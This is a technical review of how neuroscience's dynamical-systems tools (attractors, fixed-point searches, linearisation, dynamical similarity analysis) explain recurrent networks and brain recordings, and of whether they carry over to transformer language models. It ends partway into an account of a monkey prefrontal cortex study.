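# What the dynamical study of brains and recurrent networks teaches about language model reasoning

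## Neural computation as motion through a state space, and what moves in a transformer

Computation through dynamics is a framework for explaining what groups of neurons do. Researchers treat the joint activity of a neural population as a single moving point and look for the rule that governs its motion. They use dynamical systems theory, the same mathematics that describes the motion of planets and pendulums. Neuroscientists had been applying it to recorded neural activity for about fifteen years before Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) named the approach in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*.

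Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, later applied the neuroscientists' tools to the internal activity of a language model and proposed calling such work "the neuroscience of AI". Whether the tools fit a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, depends on what we treat as time. This problem hardly arises with brains, which change in time, but a transformer has several different sequences of steps that could count as time, and the meaning of words such as "attractor" depends on which one we choose.

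### State, flow and input

The framework rests on one equation:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is a list of the firing rates of N neurons recorded together, and dx/dt is how fast those rates are changing. The function f describes how the brain area turns its present activity into the next moment's activity, mainly through the wiring between its neurons. The input u is a second list of numbers, for signals from outside the area, such as from the senses or another part of the brain. The equation leaves out slow changes in the wiring. It also leaves out neurons that the electrodes missed, which matter a good deal. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge both omissions.

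Their teaching example is a pendulum without friction. Two numbers describe it completely, its position p (the angle from the vertical) and its velocity v, and in suitable units they obey

dp/dt = v, dv/dt = −sin p

Any pair (p, v) of position and velocity is a state, and the plane of all such pairs is the state space. If we hold the bob out to one side and let go, the initial condition is that position with zero velocity. The state then follows a closed loop in the plane, called its trajectory. At every point in the plane, the equations determine an arrow that shows the direction and speed at which the state would move from there. Together, the arrows make up the flow field, which is a picture of f. Pushing the bob with a finger is an input u. During the push, the state departs from the arrows. Afterward, it follows them again but from a different point, so a brief push has a lasting effect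 even though f never changed.

The same procedure works for neurons. If we count each neuron's spikes in a short window, say ten milliseconds, the counts from three neurons give a point in three-dimensional space, and successive windows give a trajectory. Some inputs to such a system carry information for the computation to use. Others, which Vyas and colleagues call contextual, stay roughly constant and shift the circuit into a region of state space where the same information has a different effect.

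### Fixed points and attractors

A fixed point is a state where the motion stops, so f equals zero there. The pendulum has two, one hanging straight down and one balanced upright. They differ in stability, which describes what happens after a small nudge. A pendulum nudged from the upright position falls away from it. A pendulum nudged from the hanging position swings around it forever without settling if there is no friction. The hanging state is an attractor only with friction, which makes the swings die out.

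Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. This definition assumes that the motion can continue for as long as it takes to reach those states, and that no varying input drives the system from outside. No part of the brain is strictly free of such input, so Khona and Fiete accept "effectively autonomous" dynamics, over periods when the inputs hold steady and do not favour some of the candidate states over others.

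An attractor can be a single point. It can also be a closed loop that the state circles for ever, or a tangled set on which the motion is chaotic. The kind that neuroscientists invoke most often for memory is the line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points: a state off the line falls back to it, while a state on the line stays where it is. Position along the line can therefore hold a graded quantity, such as how much evidence has accumulated for one choice over another. A single variable r is enough to show how this works. Let activity decay on its own, let feedback of strength w restore it, and add an input:

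dr/dt = −r + wr + u

If w is exactly 1, feedback cancels decay, the equation reduces to dr/dt = u, and r is a running total of the input. If w is 0.99, the total decays, but a hundred times more slowly than activity would without feedback. If a single cell has a decay time of 20 milliseconds, the network's memory lasts about two seconds. Khona and Fiete say that line attractors made from roughly linear neurons need this kind of fine tuning, which is why in practice people speak of lines of nearly fixed points.

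Other arrangements of fixed points work the same way. A ring suits a circular quantity, such as the direction an animal's head is facing. According to *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), a d-dimensional continuous attractor supports lasting memory of d dimensions. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) cites the ability of fish and mammals to hold their eyes at any chosen angle as a classical example.

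A ring or a curved sheet of states is also a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat up close. "Manifold" describes where activity lies, and "attractor" adds that activity returns there after a disturbance. Khona and Fiete list three signatures of an attractor: states stay close to a set of few dimensions, they flow back to it after a perturbation, and they persist there without outside input. Activity can meet the first condition for other reasons, such as inputs that vary in only a few ways, so low-dimensional activity is weak evidence of an attractor without the other two signatures.

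### A rotation that dies away

Eigenvalues make stability exact. Take two variables with the rule

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ − x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 0.1x₂

The matrix of coefficients has the eigenvalues −0.1 ± i. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it does not change. When the eigenvalues are a complex pair, the matrix turns vectors as well as stretching them. The real part, −0.1, sets the rate of decay, and the imaginary part, 1, sets the speed of turning. A state that starts at distance r₀ from the origin is at distance r₀e^(−0.1t) after time t and has turned through t radians. One full turn takes 2π, or about 6.3, units of time and leaves the state at 53 per cent of its starting distance, and three turns leave it at 15 per cent.

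Changing the real part of the eigenvalues from −0.1 to 0 makes the state circle forever, and changing it to +0.1 makes it spiral outward. If the eigenvalues are 0 and −1, the state stays fixed along one direction and decays along the other, so the system has a line attractor. In *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches* (2014), Churchland and Cunningham describe motor cortex activity by a linear rule, dx/dt = Mx. This rule produces pure rotation when M is skew-symmetric, meaning that it equals minus its transpose. Replacing the two −0.1 entries in the example with 0 gives such a matrix.

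Real circuits are nonlinear but behave almost linearly near a fixed point x*. Linearisation replaces f there with its matrix of derivatives A, so that a small displacement δx from x* obeys d(δx)/dt = Aδx. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the fixed point is an attractor, and if every one has a positive real part, it is a repeller. If some real parts are negative and others positive, it is a saddle, and states move towards it along some directions and away from it along others. Finding the fixed points of a sizeable network takes a numerical search, and the linear approximation is reliable only near each one. Vyas and colleagues illustrate this limit with the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with three fixed points. Linear rules describe it well close to each fixed point and badly on some paths further out.

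Artificial networks update in discrete steps, so the rule becomes xₖ₊₁ = Bxₖ. Along an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the state by λ, so k steps multiply it by λᵏ. This component of the state, called a mode, shrinks when the size of λ is below 1. The size of a complex number a + bi is √(a² + b²). Sampling the example above once per unit of time gives eigenvalues of size e^(−0.1), about 0.905, with a rotation of one radian per step.

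Euler's method turns the continuous rule into a stepwise one by adding the current rate of change, multiplied by the step length, to the current state. With a step of length 1, the eigenvalues become 1 + (−0.1 ± i) = 0.9 ± i, whose size is about 1.35. Because this is greater than 1, the stepwise system spirals outward, although the true system spirals inward. Only steps shorter than about 0.2 keep the decay. This matters for transformers because they update their state by the same form of addition.

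### Principal components and recurrent networks

Nobody can draw a state space with a hundred axes, but principal component analysis (PCA) can reduce it to fewer dimensions. The recorded states form the rows of a table. After subtracting the average state from each row, PCA finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives all the directions at once, with a number σₖ for each. Direction k accounts for the share σₖ² / Σσᵢ² of the total variance. Vyas and colleagues say that a hundred recorded dimensions can typically be reduced to ten or twenty with a loss of about 5 per cent of the variance. They find plots of the top two or three instructive, but want any quantitative analysis to use enough dimensions to capture nearly all the variance.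 Recordings of wrist movements that they cite support this. The dominant dimensions showed a consistent rotation, but researchers could decode the precise direction of movement only from dimensions of lower variance. PCA also gives the same components if the moments of a recording are shuffled, so a smooth curve in a plot of components does not by itself show that any rule produced it.

The other standard tool is the recurrent neural network (RNN), which applies the same weights at every time step to its own previous state and the new input. In the version used by Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, apart from a term that feeds the output back in, the update is

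x[k+1] = (1 − α)x[k] + αφ(Wᵣx[k] + Wᵢₙu[k+1])

where α sets the pace of change, φ is a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, and the two W's are matrices of learned weights. Neuroscientists train such networks in two ways. They can fit one to recorded activity, or they can give it the task the animal had, with only the inputs and correct outputs, and see what solution training finds. Since an RNN can approximate any f closely, the result is a stand-in for the circuit, with known equations, that runs quickly and accepts any input the researcher cares to try. A good fit does not prove that the brain uses the same solution. It does give the researcher a concrete hypothesis.

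### Why many researchers stopped asking what each neuron represents

The older approach described a neuron by its tuning, which is how its firing rate depends on some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line on a screen. This worked well in visual cortex but led to a long disagreement about motor cortex. Some researchers held that neurons there represent high-level features of a movement, such as the velocity of the hand, while others thought they drive the muscles more directly.

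Churchland and Cunningham compare two models of neural activity during reaching. In the representational model, x(t, c) = g(v(t, c)), activity at time t of reach c is a function of the hand's velocity v at that time. In the dynamical model, dx/dt = f(x(t, c)), f is the same for every reach, so reaches differ only in where the state starts. In their monkey recordings, the reach that drove a neuron hardest typically changed over the course of the trial. This is hard to explain if each neuron has a preferred movement, but it is expected if a firing rate is just one coordinate of a moving state and need not correspond to anything outside the brain. The dynamical model also gives preparatory activity a clear role, which is to set the initial condition.

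The tuning view persisted, and Churchland and Cunningham note that virtually all motor prostheses relied on models of that type. The dynamical view has its own weakness. If unmeasured input, including input from neurons that were not recorded, may take any value at any moment, then some u will account for any trajectory, and the equation excludes nothing. Churchland and Cunningham's version is refutable because it requires a single flow field to cover all 27 reaches in their data. Even so, Vyas and colleagues concede that the framework's predictions have been hard to falsify, because a proper test requires pushing the population to chosen states and observing what follows. They also report an experiment in which cortex needed continuous input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to generate a skilled movement. The relative contributions of f and u in motor cortex were still unsettled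 at that time.

### What a transformer does

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Fernando and Guitchounts studied, the vector has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model and 96 in the much larger GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network, and each part computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

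The feed-forward network works on each token position separately. Attention carries information between positions. Each attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far, takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from their residual streams, and adds it to the stream at the current position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In a chain of thought, the model generates intermediate steps before the answer. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) notes that such steps substantially improve results on complex problems.

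Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because someone could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Its axes are therefore an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unlike those of a neural state space, which each correspond to a cell. Rotating the residual stream preserves distances, angles and eigenvalues but changes a plot of one unit's activity.

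### Layers as time

Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that transformers have no inherent dynamics in time, as recurrent networks do. They instead treat depth as time, so that the residual stream at successive layers forms a trajectory. The form of the layer update supports this reading. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) writes it as hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + f(hₗ), an Euler step. But the step has length 1, so it follows the continuous flow only where the updates are small enough.

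Each layer has its own weights, so f should carry a layer number. The continuous version in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) is x′(t) = y(x(t), θ(t)), where the weights θ vary with t and t runs from 0 to a finite T. Mathematicians call such a system non-autonomous. A state that layer 10 leaves unchanged is a fixed point of that layer, but layer 11 may still move it.

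Ceni and colleagues explain that attraction has more than one meaning when the rule changes with time. Forward attraction follows states from now into the indefinite future. Pullback attraction fixes the present moment, starts the system further and further back in the past, and checks whether every start leads to the same set of states now. The attractor is then a family of sets, one for each time, and the rule carries each set onto the next. Neither limit exists for a stack of 32 layers, because nothing precedes the first layer or follows the last. Another standard method is to study the state together with whatever is changing the rule, which *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) does for networks driven by inputs. For layers, this means adding the layer number to the state. The rule then stays the same, but the enlarged system has no fixed point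 because the layer number rises by one at every step.

A researcher can still measure contraction over a finite number of layers by checking whether two states that differ at one layer are closer several layers later. The result depends on the measure of closeness. Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations grow in magnitude with depth, so two vectors can become closer in direction while the distance between them increases. Attention also brings in information from other positions, so the vector at the last token does not by itself determine its values at later layers. Either the state must include the vectors at every position, or the other positions must be treated as an input u that differs at each layer.

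### Tokens as time

Generation gives a more natural clock, with one tick per token. The weights are now the same at every tick, and after the prompt the model's only input is its own output. The difficulty is that the state keeps growing. For every layer and every past token, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses through attention when it processes later tokens. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) treats this store as the state of a recurrent network, replacing the usual vector with a matrix that gains a row with each token and loses none.

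A fixed point in the strict sense is then impossible, because the states after 100 and 101 tokens belong to spaces of different dimension. They cannot be equal, and no ordinary distance between them exists. A line attractor stores a number by holding a fixed-size state still, whereas a transformer appends the number to a growing record. Durstewitz and colleagues call continuous attractors like this, in some sense, a dynamical substrate for a long context window, and potentially one that needs far fewer computing resources.

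Dropping entries limits the store to a fixed size. Oren and colleagues tried this on existing models. Once the store reached a limit, they dropped the entry with the lowest attention score at each step. On a test set of whole books, the models predicted text almost as well with one eighth of the full store. They needed about half to answer questions that required finding specific details in long documents. So a model often needs less state than it stores, but how much less depends on the task, and an unmodified model still keeps every entry.

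Jaca and colleagues keep the state a fixed size by defining it as a window of the L most recent hidden vectors. The oldest vector drops out as each new one arrives, and the prompt serves as the initial condition. Attractors make sense again under this idealisation. The window stays unchanged only if all its vectors are identical, which in practice means the model repeats one token endlessly. A loop of repeated phrases would be a limit cycle, and Jaca and colleagues cite a study in which models that paraphrased text settled into periodic cycles. But attractors are defined by long-run behaviour, which a chain of thought never reaches if it stops at its answer.

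The measurements cover only the newest token's vector at one chosen layer. Its path from token to token is called a horizontal trajectory, as opposed to the vertical one through the layers. This path is a projection of the full state, so two runs can pass through the same vector and then diverge because their earlier tokens differ. They can also diverge by chance when the next token is drawn at random, as it usually is.

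### Loops as time

Some transformers apply one block of layers several times. If h is the collection of vectors at all positions and e is the embedded prompt, each pass computes hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ, e) with the same F. The number of positions is fixed for a given prompt, so the size of the state is fixed too. This is the RNN of Ceni and colleagues with constant input, and the textbook definitions apply directly. A fixed point is a state h* that satisfies h* = F(h*, e), and it attracts nearby states if every eigenvalue of the derivative of F at h* has magnitude below 1.

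However, the attractor depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Changing e gives a different map, which may have a different number of attractors. Ceni and colleagues showed this in an RNN with unchanged weights, where changing the input raised the number of coexisting stable responses from one to two. A looped model that converges on one prompt may therefore circle or drift on another, and we can only find out by measuring. The model also runs for a finite number of loops. After eight loops, a mode whose eigenvalue has size 0.9 still retains about 43 per cent of its initial displacement, so the model may produce its answer from a state well short of the fixed point.

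## Reading trained recurrent networks from their fixed points

A recurrent network of a thousand units has about a million recurrent weights, and a researcher can know all of them without knowing how the network does its task. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) searched for the states where the network stops changing or nearly stops, approximated the nonlinear rule near each one with a linear rule, and worked out the algorithm from how these regions connect. Much later work on trained networks uses this procedure, including most of the work on whether two networks trained on the same task have learned the same algorithm.

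### Searching for states where the motion stops

Hold the network's input constant, usually at zero, and write its rule as dx/dt = F(x). Sussillo and Barak define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points. Finding fixed points then becomes a matter of minimising q, which standard software can do.

Simply running the network until it settles finds only attractors, and running the equations backwards finds repellers. Neither method finds saddles, which matter because a saddle can sit on the border between two attractors and send states towards one or the other.

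Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Here q is zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin, the matrix of derivatives has rows (0, 1) and (½, −1), with eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. At the other two points, both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors. The system therefore settles into one of two stable states, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the starting points that lead to each.

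For a large network, the researcher runs it on its task and picks some of the states it passes through. The researcher then minimises q separately from each of these states, because q has many minima and only those near the network's normal activity are of interest. The next step is to linearise at every point found and sort the points by their eigenvalues. Finally, the researcher starts the network just off each unstable point and lets it run to see which attractors that point connects.

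The search also turns up slow points, where q is small but not zero. Linearisation still works there if the linear term outweighs both the leftover motion and the curvature of the rule. Another of Sussillo and Barak's examples shows why such points are worth keeping:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is −0.3, the system has two fixed points. When a is 0.3, it has none, but q still has a minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where both variables change at a rate of only −0.15. Trajectories from a wide area squeeze through this region and slow down as they pass, but a search for only exact fixed points would miss it.

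### A three-bit memory

Their best-known case is a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore needs 2³ = 8 memories, one for each combination of signs.

Sussillo and Barak started the search from 600 states and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The remaining two had four unstable directions each, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

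To check that the network uses the saddles, they varied the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 for one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle, until the state switched to the new memory. The saddle therefore marks how strong a pulse must be to flip the bit. This is better evidence than a plot of the fixed points because it comes from changing the input and watching the result.

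Training produced this layout. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by one bit, and some pairs had more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak point out that networks designed to store eight patterns have no such redundant saddles.

The method also helped explain a network whose activity never settles, with 200 units trained to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies set by a constant input. For each frequency, with the input on, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the loop that its activity traced. The linear approximation around that point had two unstable directions with complex eigenvalues, whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency. A fixed point can thus account for a rhythm even when the activity stays well away from it.

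### How long a nearly fixed state lasts

In a network that updates in steps, a perfect line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line, and training only comes close. If the eigenvalue λ is slightly below 1, the stored quantity halves in ln 0.5 / ln λ steps, which is about 69 steps for λ = 0.99 and 693 for λ = 0.999. If λ is slightly above 1, any error in the stored value grows, doubling in about 70 steps for λ = 1.01. Whether this drift matters depends on how long the task lasts.

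Sussillo and Barak showed this with a network of 100 units that had to output the average of the last two input pulses. To store these two numbers, the trained network used a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points, where an engineer might have built a plane of fixed points. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds, its state drifted along the sheet, but a normal trial took about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to do much harm. When they added random noise to the weights, the sheet stayed in roughly the same place, but the state moved faster on it and the output began to drift.

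### Sentiment as a position on a line

In 2019 recurrent networks were still popular for processing text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the fixed-point search to networks that read a review one token at a time and judged it positive or negative. The text came from Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains single sentences from film reviews. The paper covers a standard RNN and three gated versions, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Gated networks use learned multipliers to control how much of the old state to keep.

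In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in activity. An untrained network's activity spread over many more dimensions. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve, which ran in the direction of the output weights. When they started the network from a random state and gave it no input, its activity almost stopped changing within a few steps.

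Linearising at one of these points gives

Δhₜ = J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

where Δh is the displacement from the fixed point, x is the vector for the current word, and the two J's are matrices of derivatives. Under this rule, a word that comes k steps before the end of the review changes the final state by (J_rec)ᵏ J_inp x. Splitting J_rec into its eigenvectors turns this into a sum over modes:

Σ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐᵀ J_inp x)

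For each mode a, the left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of the word's effect on the network's state enters the mode, λₐᵏ is the fraction that remains at the end, and the right eigenvector rₐ is the direction in which the network stores what remains.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that positive words entered the slowest mode with one sign, negative words with the other, and neutral words hardly at all. The mode's right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points, so each "great" or "horrible" moved the state a little towards one end of the curve or the other. The state's position along the curve was therefore a running score.

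The score fades slowly. An eigenvalue λ gives a time constant τ = |1/ln|λ||, the number of tokens over which a mode shrinks to about 37 per cent of its initial size. The slowest mode had a τ of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had a τ of about 100, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.99. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end the slowest mode would retain about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, while a mode with a τ of 100 would retain only about 17 per cent.

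The linear approximation describes single steps fairly well, with an error of around 10 per cent. Over a whole review the errors accumulate, and the linearised network classified much worse than the original. The approximation is at fault rather than linearity itself, because a linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM.

The task also requires little more than counting. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 88.5 per cent on IMDB, higher than all four recurrent types. On Yelp it scored 93.4 per cent, against 95.8 for the best recurrent network. A line attractor is a natural solution to a task like this, so we can learn little about harder language tasks from finding one. The result was also not quite uniform, since the standard RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

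The running score cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies this with a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four. The trained network still had a line attractor, with one eigenvalue very close to 1. The paper also identifies separate modes through which the effects of the two modifiers die away. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), with N categories the line becomes an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a triangle for three categories.

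### Parts that several tasks share

Each of these networks had one task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks, with an extra input indicating the current task. Apart from noise, the inputs stayed constant within each period of a trial and changed abruptly between periods. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains that such inputs suit fixed-point analysis because each period has its own set of fixed points.

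In one task, the network receives a direction on a circle, holds it through a delay and then responds in that direction. During the delay, the state settles on a ring of nearly fixed points, and its position on the ring encodes the direction. The ring lies in dimensions that the output weights don't pass on to the output, so the network can store the direction without responding. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into dimensions that affect the output.

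Another task requires a response in the opposite direction. Driscoll and colleagues tested whether both tasks used the same ring by blending the two task inputs in small steps and searching for fixed points at each step. The ring changed smoothly from one task to the other, so they counted it as a single shared structure. They call such reusable structures dynamical motifs. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. For some other pairs of tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped partway through the blend. A different way of blending the inputs might avoid the jump, so this test can show that two tasks share a motif but can't rule it out.

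Driscoll and colleagues also silenced a group of units that was active in delayed responses, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In another experiment, they trained a network on some of the tasks, froze its weights, and let it learn the opposite-direction memory task by adjusting only one new input vector. Networks trained on just two tasks, one with opposite responses and one with memory, learned it about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 others. Networks with no earlier training on opposite responses learned it much more slowly or not at all. The motifs therefore predict which new tasks a network can learn quickly in this way, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between plots.

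### Whether one task leads to one solution

If training always led to the same algorithm, studying one trained network would be enough. The group behind the sentiment work ran the largest early test of whether it does. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine wave, and a task in which a cue selects which of two noisy inputs to add up. They used 96 network designs and trained each from 30 random starts.

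They first compared geometry by measuring how well a linear transformation could line up the activity of two networks. Only networks of the same design resembled one another. By this measure, a trained network could even resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function.

They then compared the fixed points. For the three-bit memory, they turned each network into a graph with a node for every fixed point and arrows recording how often the state reached one point after starting close to another. These graphs were very similar across designs. The comparison works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the fewer than 10 per cent of networks with an unusual number, which were the most likely to have a different solution. The designs also differed somewhat on the task with the cue, where standard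 RNNs added up the input with a single mode and gated networks used many modes with eigenvalues near 1.

Other researchers found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, and sorts these solutions into a handful of types. In the 2024 MIT thesis *To attract or to oscillate*, Murray studied a task in modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. Some networks moved between the points of a lattice of attractors, while others cycled continuously and computed the sum by shifting their phase, or position in the cycle.

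Murray could distinguish the two mechanisms by behaviour alone. Networks using them classified ambiguous inputs differently, and when training covered only part of the data, they generalised to the rest at different rates. This matters for animal experiments, where researchers can present ambiguous stimuli but don't have the equations.

### Comparing dynamics without listing fixed points

A lattice of attractors and a cycle have no matching fixed points to compare. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) avoids the problem by comparing the rules of motion directly. As Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, explain it, the researcher stacks each recorded state with several earlier ones, which gives a longer vector whose motion is closer to linear. The next step is to fit a matrix A that predicts each stacked vector from the one before. The distance between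 systems x and y is then

d = min over C of ‖Aₓ − C A_y C⁻¹‖

where C may be any rotation or reflection, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Allowing C to vary removes differences that come only from the choice of axes.

Two systems can be a small distance apart and still differ greatly in memory. Suppose one two-dimensional system has eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.5 along its two axes, and another has the same eigenvalues with the axes swapped. Turning one system by 90 degrees makes them match, so the distance is 0. Changing the 0.99 in one of them to 0.9 raises the distance to only 0.09, but it cuts the half-life of the stored quantity from 69 steps to fewer than 7. Changing the 0.5 to 0.3 instead gives a larger distance, 0.2, although that mode decays almost at once in both systems.

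In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared 3,400 networks on four tasks, including an enlarged version of the flip-flop memory. "Solution degeneracy" is their term for how much networks differ internally when they perform a task equally well. They measured it in the dynamics with DSA, and in the weights after matching the units of each pair of networks as closely as possible. To measure differences in behaviour, they mostly ran the networks on trials twice as long as those in training and recorded how much the errors varied.

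Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. Huang and colleagues increased the memory task from 3 bits to 32, which gives more than four billion memory states, too many to catalogue as fixed points. Making the networks larger, or adding a penalty that favours simpler structure, reduced the differences at every level. These results fit with the similarities that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found between networks' fixed points, since networks can share a broad structure and still differ in their detailed dynamics and weights. But the scale of DSA distances depends on settings that Huang and colleagues held fixed only within each task, so we cannot use their numbers to judge which of two tasks has more varied solutions.

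DSA is slow because the search for the best C has to keep it a pure rotation or reflection, and the usual method restores that property after every step. Behrad and colleagues developed a faster version that meets this requirement with less computation. It also chooses the size of A automatically, by discarding components too weak to distinguish from noise. In one test of this step, they spread a chaotic system with three variables across 128 recorded channels, and the procedure recovered three dimensions under moderate noise. In another test, the distance changed as they gradually turned a ring attractor into a line, but not when they stretched the ring without changing its dynamics.

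### The case against relying on fixed points

Some researchers think the field has become too attached to fixed points. *Improving the language for describing neural computation*, a research project outline from the Champalimaud Foundation, criticizes this emphasis for limiting which solutions researchers consider plausible.

The best evidence for the complaint comes from Qian and Pehlevan's *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025). They trained 40 networks in the ordinary way on the task with two noisy inputs and a cue, varying the random starts and initial weight sizes, and all 40 learned line attractors. They then trained a new network with a penalty whenever a linear map could predict an ordinarily trained network's activity from the new network's. The penalty excluded the activity that drives the output, because that activity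 has to match for both networks to answer correctly.

The penalised network solved the task by oscillating. The shape of its trajectory, rather than its location in state space, distinguished the two cues. Penalised networks also solved the three-bit memory task without any fixed-point attractors, storing the bits in patterns of activity that kept changing. Some of the alternative networks did better than ordinary ones in difficult conditions they had not been trained on. Qian and Pehlevan add that brain recordings often show activity changing while a memory is being held, which a network resting at an attractor would not produce.

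When thousands of networks favor the same solution, part of the reason may be that they all learned by the same kind of training. A brain learns differently, so it may not favor that solution. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) recommends several independent training runs before anyone treats a mechanism as more than an accident of one run.

The complaint is weaker as a criticism of the search itself. Sussillo and Barak argued from the start for studying slow points as well, because few real tasks need perfect memory. In the 2019 study, fixed points also remained similar across network designs even when geometry did not. Qian and Pehlevan used the same search to show that their alternative networks do not rely on fixed points. It found some unstable ones, but the networks did not use them to store the running total, at least not directly. Checking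 whether the activity passes near the points, as Sussillo and Barak did with their saddles, can show that a fixed-point account is wrong.

Fixed-point analysis has a more serious limit when inputs keep changing. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may miss the dynamics of tasks with continuously changing inputs, and that their 15 tasks produced no limit cycles. Text is such an input, since each step brings a new word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could set the input to zero when analyzing their sentiment networks because most words barely moved the state. A language model that reads text word by word and has to use every word has no comparable constant input at which to look for fixed points.

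## Choosing between motion and colour in monkey prefrontal cortex

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, gave an influential example of explaining brain activity with a network trained on the animal's task. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules and ignore distractions, while two macaque monkeys switched between judging the motion and the colour of dots. A network trained on the same task produced similar activity and solved the task with a mechanism that was new to the field. Several groups have since explained the same recordings in other ways, and members of the original team have helped show that the similarity doesn't establish which mechanism the brain uses.

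### The task and the recordings

On each trial, a monkey watched a cloud of red and green dots for 750 milliseconds while some of the dots drifted together to one side. The shape and colour of a mark on the screen indicated whether the context was motion or colour. In the motion context, the monkey earned a reward for looking at the target on the side the dots drifted towards. In the colour context, it had to look at the target that matched the more common dot colour. Motion (left or right) and colour (red or green) each came in three strengths, which makes 36 kinds of display. Every kind appeared in both contexts, so the same dots could require opposite eye movements on different trials. Both monkeys mostly followed the relevant feature and ignored the other.

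Mante and colleagues recorded in and around the frontal eye field, an area that helps select eye movements. They analysed 388 single-unit responses, each from one neuron, and 1,014 multi-unit responses, each mixing the spikes of several neighbouring neurons. They recorded most of these in separate sessions, so they built each point in their state space by averaging each unit's response over trials of one type and combining the averages. These points show the typical path for each type of trial but not how neurons vary together on a single trial.

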